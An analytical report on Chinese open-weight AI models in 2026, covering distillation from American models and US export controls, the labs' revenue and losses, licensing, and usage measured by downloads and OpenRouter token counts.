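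The chip rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for arrangements that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in other countries, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Neither the advisory nor the rule imposes sanctions on a lab for distillation. The law was an obstacle because export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation as of June, according to Osmonbekov (2026). Both houses of Congress were working on bills by May, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

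American companies' own defences may have had more direct effects. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters (via The Business Times) that it missed that date partly because distillation had become harder. Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta as OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). These reports rely on anonymous sources, but they suggest that distillation was important enough to affect a lab's plans.

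### How much computing power distillation saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) asks whether a lab can keep up with rivals that have ten times its computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch concludes that distillation probably makes a tenfold gap "several times" smaller but doesn't close it, though it calls this a weak guess based on patchy evidence.

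Part of that evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The results are in per cent:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (maths) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
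| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, so the benefit depends heavily on the test. Epoch estimates that the students saved several times the computation of initial training when judged by GPQA, and far more when judged by MATH. But three tests of maths and science can't show whether a student has also learned to write reports or run software for hours. Epoch therefore also looked at broader examples, such as the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

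DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, or four billion tokens, to distil R1. Lambert assumes that each exchange with Claude produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. By that estimate, Moonshot collected 34 billion to 85 billion tokens and MiniMax collected 130 billion to 325 billion. Moonshot's total is at most 0.3% of the 30 trillion tokens it used for Kimi K2.5, but post-training uses much smaller datasets. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, compares the labs' combined total with the 20 billion tokens of example answers used in that model's post-training, and thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model.

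He calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That may be slightly too dismissive, since DeepSeek used only about five times as many examples to distill R1 into the Qwen models. But such a small collection was more likely an experiment than the basis of a flagship model.

Reinforcement learning also limits how much a lab can gain from distillation, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Another company's model can write the tasks or grade the attempts, but it can't produce the attempts. Producing them takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning, so a lab that distils still needs plenty of chips. Training on another model's answers can also make a model worse, according to Lambert, and finding out which answers help takes research.

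The American security agencies nevertheless described distillation as the "core" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. In written testimony to the House committee in April, Kyle Chan presented it as one of several responses to scarce computing power, alongside techniques such as storing weights in fewer bits. His account fits the technical evidence better. Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial even to the Chinese labs' post-training.

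A distilled model can match or outperform its teacher, although the White House claimed in April that such models don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the claim is no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills. Lambert points to Claude Sonnet, which was once better than the larger Claude Opus, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. A student model can combine what it learns from a teacher with other data and its own reinforcement learning.

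### What a steady lag can show

Open models have stayed about four to six months behind the best closed ones by Epoch's estimates. Distillation could produce such a lag, since a lab has to wait for a new model, collect its outputs and train on them. But so could independent work with less computing power. If the leading lab has k times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of its methods), and this grows by a factor of g each year, then

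lag in years = log k / log g

Suppose k and g are both ten. The lab with less computing power is then a year behind, and stays so as long as both labs grow at the same rate. If distillation makes its computing power go three times as far, k falls to 3.3 and the lag falls to about six months. A threefold gain from better model design would have the same effect, so no one can tell from the lag which of them a lab used.

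Labs can also catch up within months without training on a rival's outputs. In 2021 a small academic team that knew only the outlines of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, came fairly close to reproducing it seven months after its release. OpenAI's o1 may have similarly helped other labs by showing that reasoning models worked.

Performance on unfamiliar problems is somewhat better evidence, because Epoch expects distilled models to do best on the skills their developers targeted. Consistent with this, open models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones, but a lab that trains hard for public benchmarks without distilling would show the same pattern. Some researchers have looked for words and phrases that a model uses unusually often. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's,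 but Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this evidence.

The tighter defences of late 2026 could provide a better test. If Chinese labs now fall further behind, distillation probably mattered a great deal. The rankings showed no such slowdown by early December. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October with a shorter lag than K3, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November even though GLM-5.5 was late. But labs could have trained these models on data they already had. The new chip rule will also make later delays hard to interpret. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times.

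### Americans distilling Chinese models

American developers can train on the outputs of Chinese models too, without using a Chinese company's API. Anyone running a downloaded model can read the probability it assigns to every possible next token and train another model to match those probabilities. This is the original form of distillation, which closed models' APIs don't allow.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines did its own initial training for Inkling but started post-training with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had published that model's weights, so Thinking Machines could legally learn from it. This gives some support to the Chinese ministry's claim that distillation goes in both directions, but not to its charge of double standards, since the American complaint is about collecting outputs without permission. The main American beneficiaries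 are developers of open models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stronger models of their own and less to gain from training on Chinese outputs.

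## Why firms give their models away and how they earn money

When a company publishes a model's weights, its competitors can sell access to the same model without paying to train it. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila, estimates that training a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million in 2026. That is probably too high for the final training run alone. At the chip prices and speeds used in the earlier estimate for Kimi K2.5, the final training run for Kimi K3 would have cost between about $20 million and $110 million. But companies spend several times as much on research and experiments as on the final run, and neither Z.ai nor MiniMax had even $150 million in revenue in the first half of 2026.

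In March 2024, when Moonshot's Kimi was still closed, the company's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing a leading model would "very likely be irrational" and that laggards were more likely to do it. By August 2025, after Moonshot had released Kimi K2, he described open release as partly a belief and partly a market strategy. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said more bluntly that Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share," a remark that Kotasthane and colleagues also quote.

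### Customers, staff and investors

Chinese developers have good reasons to look for customers abroad. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, reports that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. Moonshot was also losing users at home. Kimi's monthly users fell from more than 20 million to about 9 million by the end of 2025 as DeepSeek gained users, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*.

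Open weights help Chinese developers reach foreign customers who distrust Chinese hosting. But under a permissive licence, customers who run the model themselves or rent it from another host pay the developer nothing. The release earns money only if it also brings customers to the developer's own service.

Open release seems to attract paying customers abroad. Moonshot's API revenue from abroad quadrupled between September and November 2025, according to The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026). Yang gave some of the credit to K2 Thinking, although Moonshot released that model only in November. Moonshot's foreign revenue overtook its Chinese revenue in February 2026, and MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of the year. These customers paid the Chinese companies directly, so the figures suggest that open release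 works better as advertising than as a way around distrust of Chinese companies. But they don't measure how many of the customers would have come anyway for a good, cheap closed model.

A popular open model can also attract staff and investors. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned the company respect. Luong argues that widely downloaded models helped Moonshot and MiniMax recruit engineers and raise money. Luong also sees confidence in China's open models in the doubling of MiniMax's share price on its first day of trading. The share price is weak evidence of this, because MiniMax then earned most of its money from its own apps, such as the video generator Hailuo.

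Moonshot's fundraising in July is also hard to interpret. The company had hoped for $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Investors knew that Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights, but they had also just seen the model come close to the best American ones.

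### Selling cloud computing

Alibaba has a commercial reason to give models away, because it rents out the computers that run them. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models increase demand for training and running AI, and that Alibaba benefits. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and its AI-related revenue more than doubled.

Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this growth to developers who build on Qwen and run it on Alibaba's cloud. But the totals include customers who use AI in other ways, and developers can also run Qwen on a competitor's cloud. The explanation doesn't apply to Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, because none of them has a large general cloud business. Tsai has said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source.

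Another possible motive is to weaken American competitors. If a free model is good enough for most work, OpenAI and Anthropic can't charge as much for theirs, and they have less money for research. This strategy suits Alibaba, which still earns money from its cloud when models are cheap. It is riskier for Moonshot, which sells access to models and also earns less when prices fall.

### Help from outside developers

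Luong argues that openness improves Chinese AI through two feedback loops. In the first loop, companies download each other's models, improve them and publish the results. For example, ByteDance trained a small Qwen model to write video captions, and in late 2025 this derivative was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face. In the second, factories and logistics companies use open models and collect data that can improve later models. Luong cites a Guangdong factory that reduced repair rates by 20% by using AI and high-definition cameras to inspect products.

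The loops explain more convincingly how China benefits from open release than why a single company would choose it. ByteDance's captioning model did not make Qwen better, and a factory that runs a downloaded model keeps its data unless it agrees to share them. Yang said in August 2025 that open release doesn't help Moonshot improve its base model. He thinks it brings in customers, such as a startup that trains K2 to do legal work.

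Z.ai is more optimistic. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), it told investors that it needs open source's wide distribution to get feedback from real tasks. But Z.ai can learn much more from customers of its own service than from people who run its models elsewhere.

The benefit companies get from each other's methods is easier to see. But labs learn most of these methods from technical reports, which a company can publish without releasing the weights.

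### Encouragement from the state

The Chinese government promoted open-source AI in its 2017 AI plan, its 2021 five-year plan and its "AI+" initiative of August 2025. Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. Some provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and others pay 20% to 50% of the cost of renting computers for training. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

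Luong points out that, alongside this support, the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. American open models, which had a head start, grew from 213 to 622. But Baidu and Moonshot kept their main models closed for years after the 2017 plan and switched to open releases only after DeepSeek released R1. Cheap electricity and computing also help companies that keep their models closed. The government made open release easier and more respectable, but the timing suggests that competition led companies to do it.

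Luong's paper and the Takshashila paper differ on the state's role. Luong presents openness as part of a government plan to spread AI and reduce dependence on foreign technology. Kotasthane and colleagues think Beijing may have recognised the political value of a trend it hadn't started and then encouraged it. They cite Luong for the claim that openness is a "coherent doctrine" and not a second-best response to export controls, but Luong calls that "an open question" in the paper's introduction.

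### Does a shortage of chips explain it?

Export controls could encourage open release because a company without enough chips to serve its customers can let other companies serve them. Luong allows for this explanation, but Kotasthane and colleagues reject it as the main one. They argue that Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity, and that Alibaba, which has the most chips, publishes the most models.

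Both arguments have problems. Luong reports that data centres in some subsidised regions were only 20% to 30% full, but unused computers are little help if they are too slow or have too little memory for a model like K3. From February 2026, Z.ai had more demand than it could serve, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that Moonshot had so little capacity after launching Kimi K2.5 that some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority.

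Alibaba doesn't release the weights of all its models, either. Luong lists Qwen3-Max as the Chinese model with the most training compute in 2025, and Alibaba sold access to it only through an API.

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on the evening of 19 July, two days after it launched Kimi K3, according to TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*. It published the model's weights eight days later. This order fits the chip explanation, but Moonshot had been publishing its main models since July 2025, so the halt can't have been the reason for its policy. DoNews' *月之暗面Kimi K3驱动年收冲刺20亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused new subscriptions to a $200 plan in September because of demand for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI, which has far more computing power than Moonshot, kept that model closed.

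The shortage of computing power lowers the cost of giving a model away. Moonshot loses nothing when another host serves a customer it would have had to turn away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock" the computing power that other companies have built. He thinks limited computing power makes publishing weights more attractive to Chinese companies but doesn't fully explain why they do it. Chan's view fits the evidence better than Kotasthane and colleagues' dismissal of the shortage or the idea that companies publish only because they lack chips.

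### Revenue and losses

Companies that specialise in models now earn most of their income by selling access to models on computers they own or rent. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they must publish their accounts. These are their results for the first half of the year, from Z.ai's announcement and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The Z.ai figures use the exchange rate in its announcement, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

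| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Share of revenue from API and related services | 87% | 63% |
| Gross profit (revenue minus the cost of providing the services) | $37 million | $21 million |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $292 million | $293 million |

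In the first half of 2025, Z.ai earned 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. A year later, that share had fallen to 13%, while API revenue had grown 28-fold. Z.ai says it has become more selective about installation contracts. Open weights may also have made these contracts harder to sell, since capable customers can download a model and install it themselves.

The companies also sell subscriptions, such as Z.ai's monthly plan for programmers and Moonshot's plans for Kimi. MiniMax earned $43 million, over a third of its revenue, from Hailuo and its other apps.

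Moonshot is still a private company, and its losses are not public. Its revenue figures come from what it has told investors and are annualised, which usually means one month's recurring revenue multiplied by 12. Annualised revenue rose from $100 million in early March to $300 million in June, when more than 70% came from the API, according to TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*. It passed $1 billion in August, and Moonshot hopes to reach $2 billion by the end of the year, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*, which cites a Bloomberg story.

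Annualised revenue of $1 billion is about $83 million a month, so Moonshot probably earned more in August than Z.ai did in a three-month period earlier in the year. August was also the first full month in which anyone could download K3's weights, so publishing them evidently didn't stop customers from paying Moonshot, at least at first.

### What customers pay

Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Willison. A programmer who gives the model 10 million tokens of code and instructions and gets 1 million tokens back pays

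10 × $2 + 1 × $10 = $30

The same number of tokens costs $60 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $30 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The final bill also depends on how many tokens each model uses for the job.

Moonshot's models used to be much cheaper than American ones. In January 2026, Luong compared the average price of a million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. By the same method, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $4, more than three times as much as K2.5. Much of the price increase probably reflects the cost of running a larger model, because the number of active parameters grew by about the same factor, from 32 billion to 104 billion.

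Z.ai has raised its prices too. Its average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, while the number of tokens it processed grew more than 40-fold. This doesn't fit Kotasthane and colleagues' argument that a price war among Chinese developers pushes prices to zero and leaves open release as the way to survive. But competition is still strong for cheaper models. The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half loss narrows* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot have cut prices. Z.ai sells its smaller GLM-5.3-Flash for a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2.

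### Licences, delays and closed models

The two standard licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use a model for free as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires anyone who changes the files to mark them as changed. It grants rights to any patents the developer holds on the work, and ends those rights for any user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. A company's lawyers may prefer Apache 2.0 for its patent terms, but neither licence gives the developer a share of the revenue of companies that host the model.

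Moonshot has tightened its licence terms. The Kimi K2 licence required only that very large products credit the model. The K3 licence requires a company that hosts the model commercially to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it earns more than $20 million in 12 months. In August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was discussing a 30% share of revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Moonshot could earn as much from a deal like that as from selling access itself. If a host charged $30 for the job in the example above, Moonshot would receive $9 without using any of its own chips. If Moonshot served the customer itself at the same 24.6% gross margin as Z.ai's API business, it would keep about $7.40. Moonshot's margin isn't public, and hosts may charge less than Moonshot does, but the comparison shows why a company with too few chips might prefer licensing to serving every customer.

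Companies also delay releasing the weights. Moonshot published K3's weights 10 days after the model's launch and K3.1 Pro's 12 days after, on 4 November. Until then, anyone who wanted to use either model had to buy access from Moonshot. The delay is worth little on its own, because Moonshot's total revenue for 12 days would be about $33 million at August's rate, and it would have earned some of that without the delay.

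Alibaba publishes many smaller models, which bring developers to Qwen, but it has kept some of its largest ones closed and sold them only through its own services. A cloud company can earn money from both kinds of model. Google does something similar with its open Gemma models and closed Gemini models.

These limits fit Yang's 2024 argument that a company gives up few sales by publishing its weights when it is behind, but has more to lose as its models improve. Moonshot tightened its licence with K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. So far, it has asked large hosts for money and delayed its releases by days, but it has continued to publish its best models.

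### Can sales pay for the next generation?

Z.ai and MiniMax don't yet earn enough from sales to pay for their research. In the first half of 2026, gross profit covered 12% of research spending at Z.ai and 7% at MiniMax. Both companies also had to pay for marketing and administration.

Z.ai and MiniMax are both growing quickly, but so are their research costs. If revenue and research spending kept growing at last year's rates, Z.ai's gross profit would cover its research within about two years. MiniMax's gross profit would still cover less than a fifth of its research, because its research spending more than doubled in a year. Few companies keep growing fivefold a year, as Z.ai did, so even the two-year estimate for Z.ai is optimistic.

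Moonshot may be closer to paying for model development out of its revenue. If it had the same margin as Z.ai, revenue of $1 billion a year would leave about $250 million, enough for a final training run on the scale of K3 but probably not for all the research around it. If revenue reaches $2 billion, that margin would leave about $500 million.

For now, investors cover the losses. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash at the end of June, enough for a little over two years of losses at the current rate. Moonshot raised more money in October at a valuation of about $50 billion and plans to list its shares in early 2027, according to Sacra. These companies can therefore afford at least one more generation of models, but not from sales alone. Alibaba and Tencent are safer because they can pay for models from their other businesses.

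## Who uses Chinese open models

Chinese models are now the most popular open-weight models by every public measure of use. But these measures leave out most AI use through the large American companies' own apps and APIs, so they are a poor guide to China's overall share of AI use.

### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. In March 2025, American models had 177 million downloads in total, Chinese models had 97 million and European models had 65 million. Chinese models overtook American ones that summer. By March 2026, they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. China's share rose from 29% to 56% over the year.

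Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, or 82% of the Chinese total. Without them, American models would have been ahead by more than three to one. The most popular Qwen models are small. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters had about as many downloads as all the tracked models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of all downloads, and news.baeke.info (2026) reports that Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion. The Chinese models at the top of the capability rankings therefore contribute little to China's lead in downloads.

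Some large American models are more popular than one would expect from their test scores. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and time since release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times their target downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs.

Download counts can greatly overstate or understate use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers may add only one download. The counts also exclude downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

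*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers had 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. To exclude much of the automated traffic, the study used Hugging Face's internal data, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. It also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps loading old models that hardly anyone uses.

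Both shares are low partly because many downloads were of files uploaded by individuals and online communities, some of which compress or repackage other developers' models. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives a later count from the same project, with much higher shares for both countries and a much lower share for individuals. The later count probably credits repackaged models to their original developers. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives a fourth set of figures, from Hugging Face's spring 2026 report.

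| Source | Downloads counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models created from August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | 2025, models in their first year | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| daily.dev | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | Language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |

China is ahead in all four, but its lead ranges from about one percentage point to about 20.

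### Derivative models and research papers

Derivative models are better evidence of use than downloads, because someone had to modify the original to make them. Luong gives a total of more than 100,000 for Qwen, but such totals can include compressed copies and models that only their makers ever used.

By Lambert and Brand's count, the share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Nearly all of these Chinese-based derivatives used Qwen. Llama's share fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%, and the European share, which had reached 58% in January 2024 because of Mistral, fell to 4%. The count excludes copies repackaged for personal computers and derivatives with five downloads or fewer.

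Research papers provide a measure of use that automated downloads can't distort. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among papers using only one family of models, 22% used Qwen, 1.9% used Google's Gemma and 0.7% used gpt-oss. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices. These figures imply that about 44% of the single-family papers used an open model and about 27% used a Chinese one. Businesses may choose differently, since Qwen appeals to researchers partly because it comes in many sizes that a university can afford to train further.

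### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives customers access to models from dozens of labs through one API. It publishes the number of tokens each model processes, so it is the most quoted source on how much people use a model after its release. Chinese open models had 1.2% of its traffic in late 2024 and averaged 13% in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025).

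In 2026 they took the lead. In the week of 3 to 9 August, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens and American ones 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). China's share of the two combined was

34.25 / (34.25 + 9.17) ≈ 79%

The September figures below come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the October figures from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and the November figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The December row is the total for the nine most-used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Token figures are in trillions.

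| Week | Chinese models | American models | Chinese share of the two | All OpenRouter traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 August | 34.25 | 9.17 | 79% | not given |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 74% | 127 |
| 5–11 October | 86.74 | 18.97 | 82% | 172 |
| 16–22 November | 111.16 | 19.21 | 85% | 210 |
| Week to 7 December | 121.6 | 21.8 | 85% | not given |

The November percentages are based on totals for only the nine most-used models on OpenRouter, six Chinese and three American. About 80 trillion more tokens went to other models. The September and October totals omit a similar share of the traffic, so they probably cover only the top models too.

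Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of all OpenRouter traffic in that November week. Their share was probably below 78%, the share that open-weight models from all countries had a week later, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). It could have exceeded 78% only if closed Chinese models were also very popular.

DeepSeek accounts for most of the tokens processed by Chinese models. In the week to 7 December, two versions of its V4.1 Flash model processed 90.8 trillion tokens, three-quarters of the Chinese total in the table. Without them, the Chinese share would have been 59%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open model, processed about 5 trillion, half as many as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5.

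The ranking can also change quickly. Tencent's Hy4 flash lost 65% of its traffic in a week, which suggests that a temporary offer or a few large customers can move a model several places. Free access also matters for American models, as a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra accounted for about a fifth of the American tokens in the December row.

### Tokens, customers and money

A small number of users can generate a large number of tokens. In November, accounts that behaved like AI agents made only 21% of the requests on OpenRouter but accounted for 79% of the tokens. An agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at every step, so its average request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. A company that switches its agents to DeepSeek can therefore use more tokens than thousands of people chatting with a model.

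Counting requests instead of tokens reduces this distortion, and the Chinese lead by that measure is more recent. Google had the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August, according to Mozilla.

American models still earn most of the money. On OpenRouter, closed models, which are mostly American, received nearly three-quarters of customers' spending in 2026 but accounted for only 22% of tokens in late November. Together, these shares imply that customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. This fits Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, which describes companies using cheap Chinese models for summaries, routine coding and customer service while keeping expensive models for their hardest problems.

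OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users. Its figures leave out everyone who buys directly from a developer or a cloud company, uses a chatbot app, or runs a model on their own computers. Most customers of the large American labs buy directly. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data because its users are a limited group and the data overrepresents models that have no API elsewhere.

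OpenRouter's data leaves out an enormous amount of traffic. ByteDance's Doubao, a closed Chinese model, processed 120 trillion tokens a day in 2026, according to Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026), an investor's analysis. At that rate, Doubao processes as many tokens in about two days as OpenRouter did in the last full week of November. A great deal of AI use therefore involves closed models, even in China.

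Data from another marketplace suggest that the shift to open models is not limited to OpenRouter. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August on the AI Gateway of Vercel, an American web-hosting company. This was their first majority, though the figure includes American open models. DeepSeek alone had about 17% of Vercel's tokens in May but only about 1% of the spending, according to Wing.

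### American products built on Chinese weights

The best-documented case is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor launched in March 2026. Cursor's announcement didn't mention Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, but users found references to Kimi in the product. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the original model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

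Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots because it is cheap and about as capable as leading American models, according to Luong. There are probably many similar cases that outsiders don't know about, because companies may prefer not to advertise that they build on a Chinese model. Cursor, for example, disclosed its use of Kimi only after customers noticed.

### Where the data go

What a user types into a Chinese open model goes to whoever runs it. The weights can't send anything by themselves, so a customer's data don't necessarily go to China. According to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026), Cursor uses Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under a commercial agreement. A programmer's code can therefore go through Cursor's Composer 2 without reaching Moonshot.

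A customer of Moonshot's own API, by contrast, sends the same code to Moonshot. Luong warns that using models hosted by Chinese companies could create privacy risks. If the company rents servers abroad, the data may be stored outside China, but a Chinese company still handles it.

| Where the model runs | Who receives the text | What the public figures show |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own computers | No outside company | At most the download, not the later use |
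| An American host | The host | Nothing, unless the request came through a marketplace |
| A host chosen through OpenRouter | OpenRouter and the host | The number of tokens |
| The developer's own API | The developer | Revenue, if the developer publishes it |

OpenRouter often offers the same model from several hosts, so many of the tokens it counts as Chinese may never have reached a Chinese company. Choosing an American host protects the data but doesn't remove any flaws in the model itself, because those are in the weights.

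### How many companies use them

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), roughly estimated that 80% of start-ups already using open models used Chinese ones. Luong and many others apply this figure to all American start-ups. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* limits it to "developers building with open source tools". If a quarter of start-ups used open models, for example, 80% of that group would be only 20% of all start-ups.

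Global Times cites a People's Daily report that Chinese models regularly process more than 30% of the tokens American companies use each week, with a peak of 46%. But the data come from a single third-party platform, so they can't include what companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Surveys avoid this problem because they can cover every way of using a model. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to end up in a finished product or service. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but this result doesn't favour its cause. The published results don't separate Chinese models from other open ones, so they can't confirm either of the popular figures.

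Downloads, derivatives, research papers and OpenRouter traffic all provide strong evidence that people who choose an open model now usually choose a Chinese one. They don't show that most American companies use Chinese models, or that Chinese open models handle most of the world's AI work. The most capable Chinese models are also not necessarily the most used. Qwen's small models lead in downloads and DeepSeek's cheap Flash models lead in tokens, while Moonshot, which has had the highest-scoring open model for much of 2026, is well behind on both.

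## Why American open models fell behind and how they are catching up

American companies led in open-weight models until 2024, mostly because of Meta, which released the first LLaMA in February 2023, Llama 2 that July, and Llama 3 and 3.1 in April and July 2024. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024) that Meta could afford to give its models away because it didn't make its money by selling access to them.

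When Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, no other American company had a large open model ready to replace it. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) leaves Llama 4 out of its timeline of the main open-weight releases, and the only American entry after Llama 3.1 is gpt-oss. Meta reorganised its AI work and released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026.

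In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the release "the result of billions of dollars of research", according to Fortune (2025). The company chose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but two days later it released the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. Six months later, gpt-oss-120b was still the best American open model, while the Chinese labs were replacing their flagship models every few months.

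### Why the leading labs keep their best models closed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a lot of revenue to lose. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They say investors fear that if open models stay good enough and much cheaper, all models will become interchangeable and the closed labs will lose their profit margins. If Anthropic published its best model's weights, any cloud company could sell the same model the next day, and competitors could study and distil it more easily.

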